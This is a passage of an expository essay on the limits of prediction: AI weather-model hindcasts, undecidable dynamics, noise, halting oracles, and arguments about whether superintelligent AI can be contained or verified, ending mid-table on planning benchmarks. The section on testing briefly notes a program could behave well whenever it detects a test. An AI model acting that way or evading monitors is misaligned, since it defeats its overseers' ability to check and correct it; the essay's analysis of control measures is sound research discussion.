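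Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. After ten days, the hindcasts from the adjusted states had 86 percent less error on average than those from ERA5, and the smallest improvement was 77 percent. In a subset of 61 cases, they used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the start to fit up to 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these hindcasts of large-scale pressure patterns remained useful for 27.5 days. At 33 days, they were still better than the unadjusted ones by a statistically significant margin.

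Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere is probably predictable for at least this long at large scales. They reason that if small errors inevitably scrambled the large scales within two weeks, no starting state should give a skilful forecast beyond that.

The doubling rule shows a gap in that reasoning. If someone tosses a coin 30 times, writes the results as the binary digits of a number, and runs the rule from that number, the first digit at each step reproduces the tosses in order, although nobody could have predicted any of them. A starting state chosen with hindsight can therefore give an accurate hindcast of events that nothing in the past determined.

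Vonich and Hakim's method had less freedom than this. Its adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and it could change only about 16 numbers for every 1,000 it had to match. But each number it could change has many digits, and in a chaotic model a tiny change at the start can have large effects later. Longer hindcasts needed ever finer adjustments, so Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days with 32-bit numbers and switched to 64-bit numbers to go further. Rounding error mattered here because hindsight had already removed much of the error in the starting state.

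Testing the adjusted states on a different model is a better check. Vonich and Hakim gave all 732 to Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei. At four days, when the benefit was greatest, the adjusted states reduced its error by 21 percent on average, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. The transfer probably lost some of the benefit, because Pangu-Weather works on a finer grid and accepts only one of the two consecutive states that GraphCast uses. Still, the difference suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults.

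The 21 percent suggests that some of the adjustments corrected real errors in ERA5. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements also suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But applying the average adjustment to every starting state reduced GraphCast's error by only 1 or 2 percent. Most of the improvement came from adjustments specific to each day, which Vonich and Hakim could calculate only because they knew what weather followed. They say they have no way to find such adjustments in time for a real forecast.

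### The missing butterfly effect

GraphCast also differs from the atmosphere in the finite-horizon argument, where small eddies make errors grow very rapidly at first. When Vonich and Hakim made small changes to GraphCast's starting state, the resulting errors first shrank and then doubled about once a day.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trace this to the training data. ERA5 leaves out most small-scale motion, and networks usually learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. A network can learn from such data how small eddies affect the large-scale weather on average, but it doesn't simulate the eddies themselves, so errors can't grow in them.

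One test of this explanation used Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. It compared 12 networks that had the same design but were trained on different amounts of detail. A network trained only on the slow variables at widely spaced times forecast well, and its errors grew slowly. In a network trained on every variable at every time step, tiny errors grew very quickly, as they do in the equations themselves, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

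Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the one-hour network's. The one-hour network's errors also grew in a way more like those of a physics model, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones.

This comparison is harder to interpret than the Lorenz 96 experiment. To forecast one day, the one-hour network has to run 24 times, and its errors can build up at each step. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this a warning sign and don't claim to have found the real butterfly effect. The meteorologist Chanh Kieu likewise found, in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), that a small network forecast further ahead when it jumped straight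 to the target time than when it took many one-hour steps. Either accumulated errors or the real butterfly effect could explain that result.

Another experiment supports the idea that coarse data describe a smoother system than the real one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks to reconstruct earlier weather from later weather. Friction erases differences between states, so small errors grow very quickly when a physics model is run in reverse. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could usefully reconstruct weather up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a similar network running forwards.

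### Two weeks or longer?

Vonich and Hakim suggest that AI models may lack rapid small-scale error growth because it has little effect on large-scale weather. Durran and Gingrich (2014) provide some independent support, finding that large-scale errors present at the start may often limit regional forecasts more than errors spreading up from the smallest eddies. But the Lorenz 96 experiment shows that a network can lack the butterfly effect even when the system it learned from has it. GraphCast's behaviour and a 33-day hindcast made with it are therefore weak evidence about the atmosphere.

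Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that a model can forecast large-scale weather well without reproducing the fast growth of small errors, and that adding detail can make a forecast worse. These results don't confirm the two-week limit on weather forecasts. That figure came from models with their own rates of error growth, so it wasn't a direct measurement of the atmosphere.

Large-scale patterns may be predictable for somewhat longer than two weeks, but nobody has shown how to make an accurate 30-day forecast of individual weather systems in advance. Vonich and Hakim suggest running their adjusted states in a traditional physics model, which would be a harder test because such a model does have a butterfly effect. How far ahead prediction is possible also depends on what one wants to predict. Kieu gives only one to two days for rainfall from storms and other small weather systems, and one to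 three days for the strength of a tropical cyclone that has reached its peak.

### Estimating the present state

More computation would help most directly with estimating the present state of the atmosphere. Satellites, balloons and weather stations measure only some quantities in some places. Forecasters combine these measurements with a model to estimate the rest, a process called data assimilation. One method searches for a starting state from which the model would reproduce the observations of the past several hours. It resembles Vonich and Hakim's method but uses only observations that forecasters already have.

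The search is large because even on GraphCast's coarse one-degree grid, a state contains about five million numbers. A faster computer could compare more candidate states, use a more detailed model, and run more forecasts from different plausible states to estimate the odds of each outcome. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks can already produce kilometre-scale maps of surface weather from scattered weather stations, and that a few experimental systems go directly from observations to forecasts. But most AI weather models still start from states that physics models helped to estimate.

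Better computation can reduce the starting error, but only down to the limit set by the information in the observations. How close present methods are to that limit is an empirical question. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that reducing today's starting errors by a factor of ten would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts from about ten days to about 15. Some of that reduction might come from better computation, and the rest would need better instruments.

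### Dynamics that simulate a Turing machine

Some systems are hard to predict even when we know their starting state exactly. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described simple systems of this kind, in which a point moves within a region of the plane. A rule divides the region into pieces and stretches, shrinks and shifts each piece by fixed amounts. The digits of the point's two coordinates can represent a Turing machine's tape, just as the two stacks do in a neural network with rational weights. The piece that contains the point determines the machine's next step.

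If one piece stands for the halting state, the point enters that piece exactly when the machine halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether the point will ever enter that piece. Better measurements wouldn't help, because the starting point can be a fraction we can write down in full. We can still calculate where the point will be after a million steps by applying the rule a million times.

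A fluid can also simulate a universal Turing machine, at least in theory. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) described a steady flow that does this in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*. The fluid has no viscosity and fills a three-dimensional sphere whose geometry they designed for the purpose. The velocity at each point never changes, but a speck carried by the flow follows a path that encodes a computation. In *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror*, Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021) conclude that these paths are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every starting position, whether the speck will ever reach a certain region.

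*Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) presents a similar flow in ordinary space, without the special geometry. The flow still computes when disturbed slightly, but only if the disturbance fades quickly enough with distance. A real fluid has viscosity and thermal noise everywhere, so these results don't imply that water in a pipe can run programs of unlimited length.

### How noise makes long-run behaviour computable

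Chaos usually makes forecasts of particular events unreliable but leaves averages predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next September, but past records give a good idea of how often it rains that month. In systems that simulate Turing machines, even the averages can be unpredictable. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) cites simple computable systems for which no algorithm can calculate the long-run statistics, such as the share of time the system spends in each region.

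They then prove that a little noise removes this problem. Suppose the system's rule is computable, its states stay within a bounded region, and at each step the state lands at a random point within a distance ε of where the rule would put it. For almost every ε above zero, an algorithm can calculate the system's long-run statistics to any desired accuracy.

To see roughly why, imagine a point moving in a square one metre wide, with noise of about a millimetre at each step. The noise blurs together positions less than a millimetre apart, so the square has only about a million distinguishable cells. A program can list the probability of going from each cell to every other in one step, then calculate how often the system visits each cell in the long run. Simulating an arbitrary Turing machine would require storing ever more digits in the point's position, but the noise destroys all but the first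 few, as it does in neural networks with infinitely precise weights.

The calculation can still be slow. In general, if the rule is quick to compute and the system settles into a single long-run pattern, each further decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the time by a constant factor. If the noise is Gaussian and the rule meets a further mild condition, digits finer than the noise take little extra time to compute, because at that scale the statistics depend on the smooth shape of the noise. Braverman and colleagues estimate that the noisy system has about the computational power of a Turing machine whose memory is polynomial in log(1/ε), where log(1/ε) is roughly the number of digits that survive the noise.

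One conjecture is that no uncomputable behaviour survives noise in any system described by a fixed, finite number of quantities. Laptops are consistent with this, even though they compute reliably despite noise in their circuits. To simulate every Turing machine, a laptop would need unlimited extra memory, and no fixed, finite number of quantities could then describe it.

Gaussian noise can push the state any distance, though large pushes are very rare, so a system confined to a bounded region will eventually visit every part of it with probability 1. Such a system will eventually fail whatever its rule is, so it is more useful to ask how long failure is likely to take.

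### When a halting oracle would help

A halting oracle would be most useful for questions about noiseless systems that have no time limit. Given the exact starting point of one of Moore's systems, we could use the oracle to determine whether the point will ever enter a certain region, because we can write a program that follows the point and halts if it enters the region. We couldn't always use it to determine whether the point will enter that region infinitely often, which in general requires an oracle one Turing jump higher.

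The oracle would also answer questions that are computable but slow to compute. To forecast rain at noon on Friday, we could write a program that simulates the weather until then, halts if it rains, and loops forever if it doesn't. The oracle would answer immediately, even if the simulation would take a thousand years. We could use it in the same way to search for the states that best fit today's observations and to calculate the probability of rain across them.

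For weather, the oracle would therefore work like an infinitely fast computer. Its forecasts would have no rounding error and would reflect everything the observations and the model imply. But if the observations fit both a wet Friday and a dry one, it could give only the odds. If errors double every two days, making the instruments twice as accurate would extend its forecasts by two days, just as it would for an ordinary computer with the same model.

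## Predicting other programs and agents

Someone predicting a program can often have an exact copy of it, whereas a weather forecaster never has the exact state of the atmosphere. If the program receives no random bits or further input while it runs, its code and initial input determine everything it will do. The remaining obstacles are computability, computing time and, when the program can react to the prediction, self-reference.

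### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the halting problem is one of a very large family of undecidable problems about how programs behave. A property is behavioural if two programs must share it whenever they give the same outputs on the same inputs and run forever on the same inputs. For example, "it never outputs a negative number" is a behavioural property, but "its text has fewer than 1,000 characters" is not, and anyone can check it by counting. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

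The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" swapped.) Let G be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program p halts on an input x, we can write a new program N. On any input y, N first runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs G on y. If p halts on x, N behaves exactly like G, so it has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, N runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. An algorithm that could decide whether N has the property would therefore decide whether p halts on x.

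### The containment argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a machine far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a control program that receives the machine's program R and a description D of the state of the world, and lets R run on D if and only if the run won't harm people. They argue that nobody can write such a program.

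1. The control program must always finish, and it must be right for every R and D. It may not allow a harmful run or block a harmless one.
2. A superintelligent machine can do anything a universal Turing machine can, so R and D may contain any computation at all.
3. R can call a procedure, HarmHumans, that takes a finite time and harms people.
4. Running an ordinary computation T on an input I harms nobody, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world.
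5. Consider the program HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then calls HarmHumans. It harms people exactly when T halts on I.
6. A control program that was right about HaltHarm for every T and I would solve the halting problem, so no such control program exists.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is a very strong requirement. A control program that blocks everything prevents all harm, though it is useless. A better one could allow only the programs it can prove harmless. It would block HaltHarm in many cases where T never halts. Those would be mistakes under the first premise, but no one would need the programs blocked in those cases.

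The fourth premise also suggests a defence that needs no prediction. HaltHarm does nothing dangerous until it calls HarmHumans, so a monitor could let it run and stop it just before that call. But real actions aren't labelled as harmful or harmless. An order for chemicals may lead to a fertiliser or a bomb, and a monitor that can't distinguish the two cases will fail even if every program involved is certain to halt.

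Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the halting theorem doesn't make every program unpredictable, and that in the best case a practical checker would have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt the same practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

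### Proofs about particular programs

A theorem about all programs at once still allows many proofs about particular ones. Formal verification means writing such proofs and having a computer check them. Alfonseca and colleagues consider it unusable here because it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input.

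The choice of language matters less than they suggest. C is a general-purpose language, and in 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. They could do this because they wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. But the work took about 20 person-years, and a large neural network is much harder to verify, since nobody designs its weights by hand or has a mathematical specification of "harmless".

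*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But a laptop is expressive enough to run any program that fits in its memory, and its behaviour is easy to predict while it runs a clock. The theorems imply that any given predictor fails on some programs, but they don't settle whether a particular AI system is one of them.

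Alfonseca and colleagues compared containment with the busy beaver problem of finding which halting Turing machine of a given size leaves the most symbols on its tape. Progress on that problem has since favoured the optimists. In 2021 people believed that about 40 five-state machines ran forever but couldn't prove it. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them in 2024. The longest-running five-state machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, as many had suspected. There is still no general method, and some six-state machines halt only if certain unsolved problems in number theory turn out a particular way.

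Another reply is that real machines are finite, so halting is decidable for them in principle. As with the 300-bit machine, this is little practical help when the only method is brute force. Designing a machine so that its halting is easy to determine helps more.

### Architectures that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always behaves as intended. They propose starting with a few components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. This method yields infinitely many safe systems, but it leaves out many others that are also safe.

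They care most about halting. A feed-forward neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input has L bits, a checker could run it on all 2^L inputs and have a "judge" program approve or reject each output. In principle, this would show whether every output is acceptable, but even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 possible versions.

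Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter. The judge checks each of the network's outputs, and if it rejects one, the system gives a harmless standard reply instead. If the network and the judge always halt, every output has the judge's approval, and nobody has to predict the network. But the filter is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

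A later version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), discusses AI agents, which call a language model repeatedly in a loop. Each call halts because developers cap the number of tokens, but the loop may never end, and a judge that approves single outputs hasn't approved their combined effect. The paper suggests a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a limited number of steps, preferably closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000. At 10^18 steps a second, 2^80 steps take two weeks.

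They also suggest giving the agent a utility function

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and the cost C(t) keeps rising until it exceeds every possible reward. An agent that maximises U would eventually choose to stop. But this guarantees halting only if the agent really does maximise U, and whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers gave it is the very question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer. The counter doesn't depend on what the agent pursues.

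The paper's title also slightly overstates the result, because a program can halt on every input and still be impossible to check. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program p for n steps, and outputs "bad" if p has halted by then and "good" otherwise. It always halts, but it outputs "bad" on some input if and only if p eventually halts, so no algorithm can decide for every p whether the program that runs it is safe. To make safety decidable, a design needs a limit on the size of its inputs as well as on its running time.

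### The 2026 unverifiability argument

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that alignment can't be verified even if we consider only finite, halting machines. AGI here means a system that can carry out any computation and can rewrite itself without restriction.

He grants that for one fixed finite system, a search through all its states can decide whether it is safe. That problem is PSPACE-hard, so in the worst case the search is probably too slow to be useful. But a system that rewrites itself may end up in many different configurations, and he thinks a worthwhile guarantee must cover all of them. For a guarantee about every finite configuration, he appeals to Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures.

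Trakhtenbrot's proof also relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a statement describing a grid whose rows are moments in the machine's run and whose columns are squares of its tape. The statement requires the first row to show the starting tape, each later row to follow from the one before by the machine's rules, and some row to show the machine halting. A finite grid can satisfy the statement exactly when the machine halts, so the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the machine runs forever. A computer can search larger and larger grids and will find a counterexample to the negation if there is one, but it can't in general confirm that there is none.

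This is correct, and it shows that finiteness alone doesn't make universal checking possible. But it doesn't make any particular guarantee unprovable. For example, a one-line proof shows that the filter of Melo and colleagues produces only outputs the judge has approved, on hardware of any size that runs it correctly.

Gumbau Mezquita then considers self-modification, in which an update rule turns the text of each program into the text of its successor. If the rule depends only on what programs do, then whether an update preserves a program's safety status is itself a behavioural property, so Rice's theorem applies. If a rule turns some safe program into an unsafe one and meets a technical condition, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent certificate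 of safety.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every question with a number, and the update rule produces a successor that first computes the old program's answers to questions 0 and 1. If they agree, the successor answers every question with that number plus one. If they differ, it never answers anything. This rule makes many safe programs unsafe and meets the theorem's conditions. But if the first program always answers 0, its first successor always answers 1, the next always answers 2, and so on. The behaviour changes at every update, yet a short proof by induction shows in advance that every version is safe.

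Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar argument about supervision. He holds that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it checks, so an AGI that supervises another AGI needs a supervisor of its own, and so on without end. Proofs can avoid this regress. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a small, fixed program can check a proof written by a much more capable system. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method, called proof-carrying code, and objects that it would block safe actions whose proofs are too long. That is a real drawback, but the method still doesn't need an endless series of supervisors.

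His last main result is about verifiers that check a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage, where an algorithm chooses the inputs in advance. For any such verifier, some program behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all the others, so the verifier approves it every time. He adds that any verifier that finishes must work this way because it can't examine infinitely many inputs, but a verifier can also read the program. For example, we can tell without running it that a program that doubles its input always gives an even result.

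### What each level of oracle would verify

A halting oracle would answer many of these questions for ordinary programs. Suppose a program is safe if it never produces a forbidden output on any input, and a mechanical test can recognise forbidden outputs. A second program can run the first on more and more inputs for more and more steps, and halt if a forbidden output appears. If a violation exists, this search finds one after finitely many steps. The oracle can determine whether the search ever halts, and if it never does, the first program is safe.

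The oracle could also decide whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, a question that Alfonseca and colleagues list as undecidable. One search looks for an accepted password, and another looks for two different accepted passwords. The checker accepts exactly one password if the first search halts and the second doesn't.

Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder, because a failure is a run that never ends, and no finite search can find one. A search with a halting oracle could check the inputs one by one and stop at the first on which the program doesn't halt. But because that search uses the oracle, whether it ever stops is a halting question about an oracle machine, and answering that question for every program requires an oracle one Turing jump higher.

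| Claim about an ordinary program | Weakest oracle in the series that decides it for every program |
|---|---|
| It halts on this input | Halting oracle |
| It never produces a recognisable forbidden output | Halting oracle |
| It halts on every input | One jump above the halting oracle |
| It halts on exactly the same inputs as a second program | One jump above |
| It halts on all but finitely many inputs | Two jumps above |

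If the program under examination can itself consult a halting oracle, every row moves up by one jump. Somebody with a halting oracle could decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous for any ordinary T, but not for every T that uses the same oracle. An inspector can always do the job, then, if the programs it inspects stay at least one level below it. (None of these oracles would help to recognise a forbidden output that nobody knows how to define.)

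### Matching pennies

Two agents at the same level have trouble predicting each other even in a game as simple as matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two players that are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and copies of each other's source code. The first wins if both play the same side of a coin, and the second wins otherwise. Suppose that both predict correctly and play to win. If the first is going to play heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. The first foresees that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to play heads. Assuming that it is going to play tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. At least one of the players must therefore fail to predict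 the other.

If each player runs the other's code to find out its choice, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while taking part in the game.

A player with a halting oracle could work out what any opponent without one will do and win every round of the game. If both players have the oracle, neither can in general predict the other, just as when neither has it.

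The weaker player could protect itself by tossing a fair coin. If the first player instead chooses heads with probability 0.6, a second player who knows this can always choose tails and expect to win 60 percent of rounds. Against a fair coin, no opponent can expect to win more than half, even with an endless series of oracles, unless it can predict the coin. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins, meaning that this is the only pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

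### Rational players who never learn

Perfectly rational players who can't work out each other's choices by reasoning can't always learn to predict them from experience either. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved this in 2001 for games like matching pennies, with each player's payoffs altered by small random amounts that the other player doesn't see. In every round, each player uses past play to predict what the other will do, by any method, and then does whatever is best if that prediction is right. However long they play, at least one player's predictions almost always remain badly wrong in a substantial share of rounds.

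A rational player has reason to choose randomly between heads and tails only if both look exactly equally good. Randomly altered payoffs make such a tie very unlikely, so in nearly every round each player definitely chooses one or the other. An opponent who predicted well would foresee the choice and exploit it, but the first player, if she also predicted well, would foresee that and choose differently. Accurate predictions on both sides would therefore push the players towards choosing randomly, which rational players almost never do with these payoffs.

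The theorem holds however the players calculate their predictions, so faster computers or oracles wouldn't overcome it. But it assumes that the players predict only from past play and don't know each other's payoffs.

### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert found limits of this kind without mentioning games or programs. In his theory, an inference device is any physical system that someone can set up to address a question and that ends up indicating "yes" or "no". Examples include a computer making a forecast, an instrument making an observation and a person trying to remember something. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he stresses that the device is part of the universe it makes inferences about, so its answer is one of the facts about that universe.

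Every device therefore has at least one question it can't answer correctly, which is whether its answer to that question will be "no". This is the same problem as the contrary man, except that the device is both the predictor and the thing being predicted.

Wolpert also defines strong inference, which resembles one universal computer emulating another. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B and every yes-or-no question about B's answer, some setup of A ensures both that B has that setup and that A answers the question correctly. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) includes the theorem that no two devices can strongly infer each other.

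To prove this, suppose that A and B could strongly infer each other. B would then have a setup in which its answer is always the opposite of A's. Since A can strongly infer B, some setup of A puts B into that setup and makes A's answer the same as B's. The two answers would be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

Wolpert proves that a universe can contain at most one device that strongly infers all the others. The proof does not depend on what the devices can compute, so it applies to both hypercomputers and thermostats. He also extends the results from prediction to control.

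The theorem rules out only a guarantee that both devices will predict each other correctly in every possible setup. They may still predict each other well most of the time, and a device that fails on one contrived question may be right about everything anyone wants to know.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues found a way for equally powerful agents to reason about each other consistently, by giving up certainty on questions that would otherwise lead to contradictions. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p.

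A program can query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering "no" would be wrong because it always would. But if the oracle answers "yes" at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

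A more sophisticated program can't avoid this either, because it can't determine the exact probability. It can query the oracle about 0.49 and 0.51 and keep narrowing the range, but no finite series of answers shows that the probability is exactly 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle gives consistent answers about all such programs at once.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. In matching pennies, let a be the probability that the first player chooses heads and b the probability that the second does. The first player wins with probability b if it plays heads and 1 − b if it plays tails, so it asks the oracle whether b is above one half and plays heads if the answer is "yes". The second player wins if their choices differ, so it plays heads if a is below one half. If b were above one half, a would be 1, and then b would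 have to be 0. If b were below one half, a would be 0, and then b would have to be 1. The only consistent values are a = b = 1/2, the Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that choose their actions this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Each player is an ordinary program in the other's environment, whereas game theorists usually treat players as special objects outside the world's ordinary laws.

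The agents gain accurate odds. Each knows that the other will play heads half the time, but not what the other will do in the next round. The model also assumes that everyone consults the same oracle. If a game has several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right, the oracle's answers determine which one the agents play. Two agents with different reflective oracles might drive on different sides and crash.

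### Learning to predict opponents

The agents in *Reflective Oracles* already know their world. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) consider agents that have to learn about their world and one another while they play.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in a repeated game who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Roughly, this means that each player gives positive probability to what the others are actually doing. This condition is hard to meet because what the others are doing depends on their own beliefs. Meeting it requires a list of strategies that contains the best response to any reasonable beliefs about which strategies on the list the others are following.

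Short lists of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such list contains, for every round t, the strategy of cooperating until round t and then defecting forever, or defecting forever as soon as anyone defects earlier. If you think I will probably start defecting in round 50, your best response may be to start in round 49, and that strategy is also on the list. But the list works for only one game, and it leaves out nearly all the strategies a player might use.

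The set of all computable strategies is much richer, but a best response to beliefs spread over all of them is generally uncomputable, for much the same reason that AIXI is, and so falls outside the set. The set of all strategies is too large, because it is impossible to give a positive probability to each of uncountably many strategies.

Wyeth and colleagues use the class of strategies that a coin-tossing program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class includes every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole class, because the oracle can find them. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs eventually come within any chosen ε of a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

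They also cover players who don't know which game they are playing and use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a possible world at random, with probability proportional to its belief in that world, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 as play continues.

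This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem because the assumptions differ. Foster and Young let payoffs vary over a continuous range, so no player can give a positive probability to every possible game. Wyeth and colleagues draw games and strategies from countably infinite lists, so their players can give every entry a positive probability. The shared oracle also supplies randomness exactly when two actions are tied.

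Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an outsider with a halting oracle could calculate, to any accuracy, the probability that each agent takes each action. The outsider could do this for a whole society of these agents, even though two players with halting oracles can't in general predict each other. None of these results includes a useful time limit, and the theorem doesn't specify a number of rounds by which the players must have learned.

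### Public and secret predictions

A man who raises whichever hand he was predicted not to raise can defeat a prediction only if he hears it. Melo and colleagues give a similar example, in which an author checks a library catalogue for a prediction of whether he will write a sequel, then does the opposite.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can be correct even if people react to it, provided that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in what they do. Suppose a traffic service announces that a share x of drivers will take the bridge, and the share that actually does is 0.9 − 0.5x, because some drivers avoid the crowd. If the service announces 80 percent, only 50 percent will take the bridge, but if it announces 60 percent, 60 percent will. No published forecast of the contrary author's choice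 can be correct, because he jumps from one choice to the other in response. A reflective oracle makes a correct forecast possible by letting the subject's choice be random.

An agent that has the predictor's code, its data and enough computing power can work out a prediction even if it is never announced, as D does with its copy of H in the halting proof. The prediction stays secret only if the predictor has something the agent lacks, such as private data, private random bits or much more computing power.

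A private coin also changes what testing can show. Gumbau Mezquita's deceptive program passes every test because an algorithm fixes the test inputs in advance, and the program can run that algorithm. If the tester instead draws 1,000 inputs at random after the program is finished, a program that fails on 1 percent of all inputs has only about four chances in 100,000 of passing them all. A program that fails on one input in a billion would almost certainly still pass, though. The program must also have no way to distinguish a test from real use, or it could behave well whenever it detected a test, without having to predict the inputs.

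## Controlling physical systems and planning

Choosing how to control a furnace or a delivery van can be a hard computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. This is true even though predicting what these systems will do doesn't cause them to do the opposite, as it might with an opponent in a game.

### Classical planning

In classical planning, the planner knows the starting state and the exact effect of every action. A common version called STRIPS describes the world as a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Driving a truck from Paris to Lyon, for example, requires the truck to be in Paris and leaves it in Lyon. The planner must find a series of actions that leads to a goal.

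*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest problems in PSPACE, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. The problem is hard because actions can imitate the steps of a Turing machine with limited memory, so that a plan exists exactly when the machine reaches a certain state. It is in PSPACE because a program can search for a plan without storing it. To check whether a plan of at most 1,000 steps leads from one state to another, the program tries every possible halfway state and checks each half the same way, reusing its memory.

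Some restrictions make planning easier. If actions can only make conditions true, a plan never needs more steps than there are conditions, and planning is NP-complete. If each action has one postcondition and no precondition requires a condition to be false, planning takes polynomial time. A slightly modified version of stacking toy blocks belongs to this class, because a planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers. But the effects of small changes to the rules can be difficult to analyse. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues are still investigating whether planning is NP-complete when every action has one precondition and one effect (*Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, 2026).

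A system with a halting oracle could decide at once whether a plan exists, and could find the plan by querying the oracle about one action at a time. But the oracle couldn't reduce the number of actions a task requires. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The next move is always easy to work out, but at one move a second, a stack of 64 disks would take about 585 billion years.

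Planning programs do not need an oracle to do well on many tasks of practical size. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with specialised planners on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. Some tasks had as many as 477 blocks or needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. The specialised planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, and a separate program checked the language models' plans. A second test replaced all meaningful names with random strings. This table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with Scorpion Maidu, the strongest specialised planner.

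| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (45 tasks) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
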